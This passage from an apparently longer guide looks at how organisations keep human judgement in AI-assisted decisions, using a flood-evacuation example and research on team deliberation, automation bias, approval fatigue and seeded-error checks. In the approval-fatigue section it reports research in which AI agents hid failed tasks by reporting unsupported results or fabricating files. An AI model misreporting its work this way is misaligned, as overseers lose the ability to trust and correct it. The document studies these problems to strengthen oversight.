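The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for finding evidence against explanations, and described it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They work across each row, asking whether that piece of evidence fits each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

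The flood team found out why there was water in Mill Street by sending a patrol. Suppose instead it had to work from four facts.

| Evidence | River has risen early | Drain has blocked | Debris is diverting the river | Water main has burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is water in Mill Street | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The gauge reads below the bank | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The drain is running freely | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
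| The water is brown | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |

The first row fits every explanation, so it cannot help the team choose between them. Someone who believed that the river had risen early could still cite that row as support, along with the free-running drain and the brown water. Each of the other rows counts against one explanation, leaving debris as the only one with no evidence against it. Heuer also told analysts to ask how their conclusion would change if an important piece of evidence were wrong. If the gauge is faulty, an early rise in the river becomes possible again.

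The team can apply the method to plans by asking, for each one, what it would expect to see if that plan could not work. A forecast of heavy rain is consistent with every plan, but water on the higher road is strong evidence against the plan that uses buses.

Trials of this method have had mostly disappointing results. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probability judgements were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaging several analysts' judgements, reduced errors substantially. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some steps, and that the evidence on whether the method reduced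 confirmation bias was mixed.

The flood team should therefore use the table to find facts worth checking. The team should not decide by counting entries, because one solid fact can outweigh several weak ones.

### The premortem

Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. In a premortem, a team imagines that it has carried out its plan and that the plan has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down why, and then everyone reads out their reasons. Explaining an imagined failure makes it easier for people to voice doubts, because nobody has to oppose the plan.

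The flood team might imagine that it moved residents upstairs and one of them died. The social-care officer writes that a power cut stopped a resident's breathing machine, and the police officer writes that people went back down to rescue their cars. The team can find out within minutes who depends on electrical equipment and arrange to move those people first.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than the other methods of criticism did, such as listing pros and cons. This is useful if people start out too confident, as they often do. But the experiment measured confidence and did not show that the premortem produced better plans. Less confidence could even do harm if it led a team to drop a sound plan or keep debating when it needed to act.

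Generative AI can suggest more ways a plan might fail, including ones people might not raise for fear of offending a colleague. But it can easily produce dozens of plausible failures, just as it can produce dozens of plausible plans. The team should first write its own list of reasons the plan might fail, then ask the tool for a few more, and check only those that would change the decision if true.

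### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would give people evidence for and against each option they were considering, without necessarily recommending one. They could also add an option of their own and see the evidence on it. Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and then explain it, which invites the user to accept or reject it.

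With this approach, the head would ask for the strongest evidence for and against each of her three options, and for the name of someone who could confirm that evidence, rather than asking which option is best. She would still have to weigh the evidence herself.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who saw evidence for and against the possible answers decided more accurately than those who received a recommendation, and relied less on the system when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. The system calculated the evidence statistically, so each item reflected something in the data, which isn't guaranteed when a chatbot writes the arguments.

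*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Workers who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and faster, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing workers arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than those who used the search engine, so reading such arguments does not replace looking up the facts.

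### AI as a critic of its own options

Asking the tool to criticise its own plans could provide the second check that cuts the risk from 8 per cent to 2, or it could repeat the original mistake. If the tool's map shows the closed bridge as open, a critique based on the same map will probably pass a plan that crosses the bridge. Starting a new session does not help, because the map still shows the bridge as open.

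Research on self-criticism gives mixed results. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Developers have since trained models to check their work as they go, so newer ones may do better. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with these critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones.

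Walsh recommends "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise another system's output. A different company's model might have different weaknesses, but it will not be fully independent of the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than approval from a fully independent check would be.

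An AI critic is most likely to help when it has information the planner lacked, or a narrow task with a definite answer, such as checking whether a timetable has one bus in two places at once. For broader criticism, the team can ask it which assumption would most damage the plan if false, and how to check that assumption. A bad suggestion then takes one phone call to rule out. Even so, three false alarms at ten minutes each would use up half the time available for checking.

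### More output, less review and no rise in reverts

There is evidence from software development that organisations can accept far more AI output without a visible rise in failures. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output. By April 2026, developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

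Total volume roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also reviewed less closely. The share of changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend, with human comments per thousand lines of code at roughly half their early 2024 level.

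Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of the total, whereas their share would presumably have risen if the lost human review had been catching many bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. People may have been reviewing changes that did not need it, or the AI reviewers may have caught enough of the mistakes.

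He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they call reverts a coarse measure. Reverts miss unnoticed faults and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company's label for AI-written changes may also have been biased towards safer ones. The study covered only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools.

The result supports light checking where an organisation can detect a mistake and undo it, as programmers often can within minutes. The flood team cannot undo an evacuation, so it has to do its checks before deciding.

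The patrol found the uphill footpath under water, which rules out one of the head's three options. The higher road is open, but the depot has drivers for only half the buses. The three-storey blocks are solid, but two residents depend on electrical equipment. Both of these options are still workable, and no further check can determine which weakness the head should accept.

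## Deciding as a team and recording the reasons

At ten to three, the head of the flood team has two workable options. She can send buses along the higher road or move residents upstairs in the three-storey blocks. She is responsible for the decision, but her four colleagues know things about the river, the roads and the residents that she does not, so she calls a ten-minute meeting. The AI tool's plans are already on the screen in full sentences, which may affect what her colleagues say or leave out.

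### How AI material changes a discussion

Colleagues are more likely to approve a draft without changing it when it looks polished. Learning for Sustainability's *Working with AI in the room*, a practitioner's account based on experience rather than data, describes people bringing AI-generated plans to strategy meetings "already appearing complete". Whoever brings such a plan may mean it as preparation, but colleagues can feel that the difficult thinking has happened elsewhere. They then endorse a plan they did little to shape, and still take the blame if it fails. A software engineer told Vishwarupe and colleagues, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

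In *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, Hussain and Sveen (2026) studied how teams evaluate AI output when they cannot be sure of its quality. The teams experimented repeatedly with the tool, relied on rules of thumb, asked whether the output seemed plausible and refined their judgement afterwards. Members reached a verdict partly by negotiating with one another. Discussion helps more when someone contributes a fact that the plan lacks, such as how many drivers are at the depot, than when members merely agree that the plan reads well.

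AI-written summaries can also hide disagreement. According to Learning for Sustainability, people often feel misrepresented by AI summaries of their meetings, and find a tidy, confidently worded record hard to challenge. The evidence from public consultations is firmer. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that when 18 language models summarised 3,000 written opinions on ten questions about technology and public policy, the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. Summarising hundreds of strangers' opinions is different from taking minutes for five colleagues, but a similar loss could matter more in a small team. For example, if the transport officer is the only one who has spoken to the depot and the only one who doubts the bus plan, a summary of what "the team" thought could leave out those doubts.

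When team members use AI separately, their colleagues may not see how they judged its output. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave 12 AI researchers, working in three teams, 100 minutes to produce a research paper with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. Silent observers logged 33 uses of AI. They recorded that the teams accepted one output and modified five, but noted no decision about the other 27.

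Members may have evaluated the output privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record it, so those gaps do not prove that nobody evaluated it. But participants in all three teams complained that they could not absorb so much material in time. In one team, members struggled to follow unexplained acronyms in a teammate's AI-drafted summary. Another team stopped using AI to design its experiment. The pilot had no comparison group, so the short deadline might have caused the same trouble without AI.

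The shared software that Guan and Rieh propose would also record who made each contribution and let colleagues reject, revise or reverse it. They have not tested the idea, but the flood team could do much the same on a whiteboard by writing a name and a source beside each claim.

### What experiments on teams have measured

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one technical specialist. Participants spent a day on product problems from their own business units, and expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

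Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI did not score significantly higher than pairs without it.

The experiment also measured how well people chose among ideas, separately from how good the ideas were. Participants wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, while people with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because their five were better to begin with.

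Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool's agreeable replies may have weakened people's judgement, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped to develop them. They tested neither explanation, and participants may not have used the tool when choosing. The result gives the flood team a reason to use AI when listing options and to be more careful when picking one.

Teams may also benefit from knowing when to bring AI into a conversation. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, put 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap in pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call, then ask Microsoft's Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. These pairs produced fewer documents, and worse ones. Sankaran and Banerjee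 put the difference in quality at about five points on a 22-point scale.

This is weak evidence against talking first, because one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and the AI system that graded the documents was sensitive to their length. Many people also could not follow the procedure. Of the 165 people the researchers classified, 77 could not meet their partner online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 did both. The experiment does show how much a procedure can hinder a hurried team if it depends on technology that may fail.

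AI was more helpful when it managed the discussion and left the answer to people. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that no one else had. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only if members shared what they knew.

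In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when members agreed too quickly. It was not given the candidates' ratings or the right answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent) when the facilitator wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately, and 15 of 46 (33 per cent) when there was no facilitator.

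Some of this gain may have come from agreement rather than better judgement. A group succeeded only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. But groups whose facilitator wrote to everyone also shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member had, an average of 2.3, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. The experiment did not test the three kinds of message separately, so it does not show which ones helped. Córdova and colleagues also leave open whether a facilitator would help colleagues who know one another, or a group whose question has no correct answer.

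None of these three experiments made responsibility a main outcome. The researchers measured the quality of the work or the choice, and asked people about things such as their emotions, their workload and how useful the AI was. They did not report whether participants could defend the result without the tool, or whose judgement had settled it. At Procter & Gamble, many people kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, and the quality scores cannot show whether they judged each sentence carefully.

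People tend to leave more work to an AI partner than to a human one, but they do not always defer to AI in a group. In *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025), students and designers working together on art for a stage performance tended to put their human colleagues' suggestions ahead of the AI's.

### Running the meeting

The flood team can organise its ten minutes in five steps:

1. Someone says which material came from AI and what people have checked.
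2. Members give the facts they know before they say what they prefer, starting with the least senior.
3. One person argues against the leading option.
4. The decision owner chooses and gives her reason in her own words.
5. She asks who disagrees, and each objector writes down why.

In the first step, the transport officer explains that the tool wrote the bus timetable, that the depot has confirmed the number of drivers, and that the idea of moving people upstairs came from the team. People may be reluctant to volunteer this information, because an error in AI material can embarrass whoever brought it, so the head should ask for it at every meeting. In student focus groups, Anis, Ho and colleagues (*The New Normal?*, 2026) found that team norms and instructors' expectations shaped how students verified AI output and how much they relied on it.

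Team members share facts before preferences because hearing preferences early can make people pay less attention to the facts. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. Their experiments did not test speaking order, but a junior member who speaks before the head cannot defer to an opinion the head has already given.

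The transport officer, who joined last month, says that the depot has drivers for six buses with 50 seats each. The district has 600 residents, so the buses would need to make two trips, and the second could not cross the higher road before ten past four. The hydrologist expects that road to flood at about four. Neither the transport officer nor the hydrologist could have ruled out the second trip without the other's information.

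The head now favours a combination. The 260 people who live in bungalows would leave by bus, and the 340 in the three-storey blocks would move to the upper floors, except for the two who depend on electrical equipment. Those two would take the first bus. She asks the police officer to argue against this plan.

Someone who really disagrees is usually better at challenging a group's thinking than someone assigned to disagree. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted groups to produce more and better solutions than an assigned devil's advocate did. So the head should first ask whether anyone disagrees, and assign a devil's advocate only if nobody does.

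AI can also supply counterarguments, but it should not present a person's objections as its own. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four and randomly assigned three in each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". When an AI system regularly questioned the majority's view, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected the anonymity to make them feel safer.

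When the head chooses, she should be able to explain why without reading from the screen. She might say, "We have seats for everyone in the bungalows but not for the whole district, and we can't count on a second trip. The blocks are solid, so people there are safer upstairs than waiting for a bus." If she has no reason of her own beyond "The tool ranked it first," she has not finished deciding.

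The head does not need everyone to agree. The police officer still thinks people in the blocks could be cut off overnight. She accepts that risk and has him write down his objection, because he might be right and the team will need to watch for it.

### Whether having to give reasons improves a decision

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), and concluded that expecting to justify one's judgements helps only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached their judgement and have a legitimate reason to ask.

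Without these conditions, accountability can do harm. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, and people who have already committed to a choice tend to look for ways to defend it. Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that accountability can also make people give more weight to irrelevant details. This could be a particular problem with generated plans, which can run to many pages.

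Lerner and Tetlock distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. Process accountability generally led to better judgement in the research they reviewed. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, for example, it made people less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product.

A later study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), complicates this. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their process, although process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge. The forecasters made many predictions and could learn from the results, but the head of the flood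 team makes only one such choice, so judging her by the outcome would partly reward or punish her for the weather. The hydrologist, who forecasts the river every day, should answer for her accuracy too.

Accountability can also reduce automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students in a flight simulation relied less on a faulty automated aid if they had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two made automation bias errors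 as often as people working alone.

The participants in these experiments used cockpit instruments and didn't have to compare pages of fluent argument, but the results still suggest how to ask for reasons. The head should know before the meeting that someone will ask how she decided. An emergency planner from another town would be a better questioner than the manager who bought the AI tool, because the head could guess what answer the manager wanted.

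### A one-page decision record

The record should show how the team decided and include only what the team knew at the time. The social-care officer fills it in during the meeting.

| Entry | The flood team's record |
|---|---|
| Question | How do we protect the 600 people in the low-lying district? Decide by 3 p.m. |
| Frame | Keep people away from the water with the drivers we have. The tool treated the problem as moving everyone by bus. |
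| Choice and reason | Bungalows leave by bus, blocks move upstairs. "We have seats for everyone in the bungalows but not for the whole district, and we can't count on a second trip." |
| Options rejected | Everyone by bus: 300 seats for 600 people. Everyone upstairs: no room in the blocks for 260 more. Walking uphill: the footpath is under water. Waiting or doing nothing: the river is already in Mill Street. |
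| Evidence checked | Six drivers: transport officer, call to depot. Higher road open, footpath flooded: police officer, patrol. Road dry until about four: hydrologist, gauge and forecast. Both residents with equipment can travel: social-care officer, calls to their carers. Not checked: whether the blocks will keep their power. |
| AI's part | Wrote the bus routes and timetable. Did not choose the plan. |
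| Dissent | Police officer: "The blocks could be cut off overnight and we have no boats." |
| Decision owner | Head of the flood team, 2.58 p.m. |
| What would reverse it | Water on the higher road before the last bus leaves: anyone still waiting goes to the blocks. A forecast that water will reach the blocks' upper floors: buses go to the blocks first. |

The record keeps the police officer's objection in his own words, because a summary might reduce it to "some concerns about access". It also notes that nobody has checked the power supply, so the team knows what to find out next. The last entry, on what would change the plan, matters most once the buses have left. If the team has agreed on those conditions in advance, the head can change the plan without first having to admit that she was wrong.

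Sankaran and Banerjee predict that teams will challenge and correct their course more often if their software records who owns each decision. They have not yet tested this.

### When the record becomes paperwork

One objection is that people will fill in the form without thinking, as they do with many forms. The entries would soon read alike, and the record would give false reassurance about weak decisions, just as a signature does. Keeping the record would also take time from the decision itself. The reviewer in the earlier example can check 32 cases in a shift at 15 minutes each. If she also had to spend six minutes on a record for each case, she could check only 22.

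An organisation should therefore keep full records for decisions that are hard to reverse and have several plausible answers. For routine cases, a line giving the reason may be enough. Even the flood team should not delay the buses to complete a table. Before the order goes out, the team needs to write down only the choice, the reason, any dissent and what would reverse the decision. It can add the rest once the buses are moving, because it can check those details against phone and radio logs.

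A more serious objection is that AI can write the record afterwards. Its account of the head's reasons would read equally well whether she had thought about the choice or picked the first plan on the list. People also invent reasons after the fact, but it takes them some effort. Software could type up the notes and fix the spelling, but the head's reason and the objections should come from the people concerned, before anyone knows how the decision turned out. If writing would take too long, the head can record herself on a phone in 30 seconds.

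Fear of blame can also lead an owner to leave the most useful parts out of a record. If she expects lawyers to read it, she may omit her doubts and the facts she did not check. An organisation cannot promise her that no court will see the record, but it can promise not to punish her for an honest entry, such as the one about the power supply, if she made a reasonable choice with what she knew at 2.58.

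## Checking over time that people still decide

The flood team will probably use its AI tool again next winter. If the plans keep turning out well, members may stop phoning the depot and just read out what is on the screen. This could happen without any change to the rules, and the head's name would still be on the record. An organisation therefore has to check from time to time that its people still decide, but most of the figures it could use are easy to misread.

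### Why a sound arrangement decays

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice at the task, so her skill fades, and she loses track of the process because she no longer controls it from minute to minute. But machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

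People come to rely more on a system that is usually right. If it is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every output will find nothing to correct in 98 of them. A mistake she misses may be discovered months later or never, so after a year of taking shortcuts she may be approving outputs out of habit.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with generative AI, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking long-term use of AI to fading skills, less critical thinking and a reduced ability to spot abnormalities. They worry most about people who are still learning a job, who may never acquire the skill to judge AI's work. They ran no experiment for this position paper, and some of their evidence is indirect. For example, they cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which do not show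 that a reviewer misses more errors.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

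The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or searched less carefully without the software's prompts. Patients may still benefit overall, because in many trials such software has helped doctors find more adenomas while it is running. But a hospital that relies on the software needs to know how its doctors would manage if it failed.

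### Approval fatigue with AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and often asks permission first, for example before changing a file or sending a message. Its user has to judge whether each step is safe while doing her own work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool choices faster than anyone can read them.

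Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and a careful reading of each takes 90 seconds. Reading them all would take five hours, whereas clicking "approve" after three seconds on each would take ten minutes. Since nearly all the requests are harmless, a user who approves them quickly will get the same results as a careful user on most days.

Tired people may drift towards whichever response takes less effort, which is not always agreeing with the software. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept a medical system's alerts as they received more of them. Ignoring an alert is easier than acting on it. When an agent requests approval, however, the easier response is to approve without investigating.

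Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving people's attention for requests that need judgement. An organisation can set rules in advance, as Baum and colleagues propose, have software check whatever does not need judgement, and group related actions into one review. If these measures cut the 200 requests to 20, the user could read them all in half an hour. The organisation would then have delegated the other 180, so those should be actions that someone can easily undo. Reviewing actions in batches helps people see how they fit together, but a harmful one may be easier to overlook in a long batch.

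Users should not rely on an agent's account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. They recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.

They also describe how careless approval could make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour such output, which would make careful review even less likely. They present this loop as a possibility and have not shown that it is happening.

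### Will people adapt?

Some critics expect people to learn when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, so they think the effects on thinking will be modest and temporary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt to them. Their reply is persuasive for agents that take many steps quickly, but less so for a stable tool with a narrow job. People also adapt best when they find out about their mistakes, and reviewers often don't find out about theirs.

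Other critics think better explanations and fuller logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own proposals are changes to the software. But reading an explanation takes attention, which long sessions wear down, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Changing the interface also can't shorten a reviewer's shift or remove a target that rewards agreement.

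Even an organisation that delegates a task to an AI system with a proven record has to keep measuring, because the record may not hold for the next version or for different cases. The boldest critics think oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences cannot correct a system if those people no longer judge carefully.

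### Testing people and AI together

An organisation that tests its AI system and its staff separately can miss how one affects the other. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their study in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

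Participants worked without AI or with an AI system that gave the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, marked the relevant data on a display of vital signs, or did both. They performed 53 to 67 per cent better than they did without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the marked data to the prediction made no significant difference, and the marked data alone had a similar but weaker effect.

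Nurses and software seemed to have complementary strengths, because the software struggled with cases that nurses working alone found easy. But on those cases, the software's misleading predictions led nurses to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that this happened even when the data on display did not support the prediction. Further analysis suggested that the nurses erred because they could not reliably tell when the software was wrong, not because they had stopped trying or knowingly handed the decision over.

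The percentages describe ratings of concern, mostly by students, and no patient's treatment depended on them. A nurse on a ward could also examine the patient or ask a colleague. The study still shows why an average can mislead. Suppose performance improves by 60 per cent in 95 cases out of 100 and falls by 108 per cent in the other five. The average improvement is still about 52 per cent, and a hospital that saw only that figure would not know that performance had fallen in five cases.

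Morey and colleagues designed the study using a method they call Joint Activity Testing. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. The testers:

1. choose realistic cases of varying difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it does badly
2. have people work on such cases with and without the AI
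3. compare the results separately for each level of AI performance.

The flood team could try this with three past floods. The tool's plans would be sound for the first, slow but workable for the second, and reliant on a closed bridge for the third. If the team did well only on the first, it would know that it depended on the tool being right. Repeating the exercise each year with different floods would show whether that dependence was growing.

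The method takes expertise, time and money, as Morey and colleagues acknowledge, and no set of cases can cover everything that might go wrong. They therefore recommend helping people recognise and recover from unexpected faults, rather than only patching each fault a test reveals. Most of the evidence for the method comes from the group that developed it, and Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* promotes it for commercial use. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive".

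### Four everyday measures

Between such tests, an organisation can watch for signs that its reviewers have stopped making their own judgements. Asking them is not enough, because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. Morey and colleagues cite a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The table lists four things to measure instead.

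| Measure | Worrying sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers reject fewer and fewer outputs | The AI system may have improved |
| Time per decision | Approvals take far less time than an independent check | Practice makes people faster, and an open file may mean that someone is at lunch |
| Reasons given | Reasons repeat the system's wording | Software can write reasons in fresh words |
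| Unaided practice | People do worse without AI than they used to | People who do well alone may still defer when AI is present |

A reviewer's override rate can fall because the system makes fewer errors or because she catches fewer of them. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of its errors and never rejects a correct answer, so she overrides it in 4 per cent of cases. A year later her override rate is 0.8 per cent. The system might now be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, with the reviewer as alert as before. Or it might still be wrong in 5 per cent, with the reviewer catching only 16 per cent of the errors.

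Someone can independently check 100 of the outputs she approved to find out whether the system has improved or she has stopped looking. The sample will probably contain no errors if the system has improved, but it will contain about four if she has stopped looking. NaviHealth could have learned more from such a sample than from counting how often its staff agreed with the estimate.

Time per decision should be compared with how long an independent check takes, such as the 15 minutes that the reviewer with 120 cases needed. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people spend longer on more complex cases. They would track how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because they think someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

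Written reasons are most useful if someone asks about them later. A colleague could pick one of last week's cases and ask the reviewer, away from the screen, what would have changed her mind. An articulate reviewer may answer well without having thought much at the time, and an expert may recognise a bad plan before she can explain what is wrong with it. The colleague should therefore compare the reviewer's answers with what she checked.

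Unaided practice can preserve skill as well as measure it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, partly so that the organisation always has someone who understands the work. Practising on past cases with known outcomes avoids exposing anyone to worse decisions. But the results show little about what people do when the software disagrees with them. In the heart-sound trial, physicians' final answers got worse even though their own first answers did not.

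Mitchell and colleagues warn that all of these measures can become a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. If managers demanded an override rate of 5 per cent, reviewers could meet it by rejecting every twentieth case. Managers may also be tempted to use the data in performance reviews. An organisation can reduce this temptation by reporting results for a whole team and keeping them out of decisions about pay.

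### Seeded errors

A more direct test is to plant known mistakes in the AI system's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes "canaries". Airport security has long used software that similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60 per cent. Twenty is a small sample, so her true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of rates that fit the result, where *p* is the share she caught, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

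(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the range is about 39 to 78 per cent, so she may be missing anywhere from about a fifth of the errors to well over half. If she caught 16 of 20 six months later, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 120 caught out of 200, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent, but if she reviews 120 cases a shift and one in 50 contains a seeded error, reaching 200 seeded errors would take 84 shifts. Pooling results across a team is quicker, although it can hide one person who has stopped looking.

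The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If the reviewer found 30 real errors in the same period and catches 60 per cent of all errors, there were about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), so she missed about 20. The ends of the range give between eight and 48 missed errors. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, which is often untrue. A plan that solves the wrong problem, for example, is harder to plant and to find than a wrong date.

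Seeded errors are therefore best based on mistakes the system has made. The organisation should also count how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. Reviewers should know about the test, but not which cases contain the errors. Too many seeded errors would make reviewers more alert than usual and inflate their results. Someone has to remove every seeded error before it takes effect, whether or not the reviewer noticed it. The flood team should plant the closed-bridge error only during an exercise.

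### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

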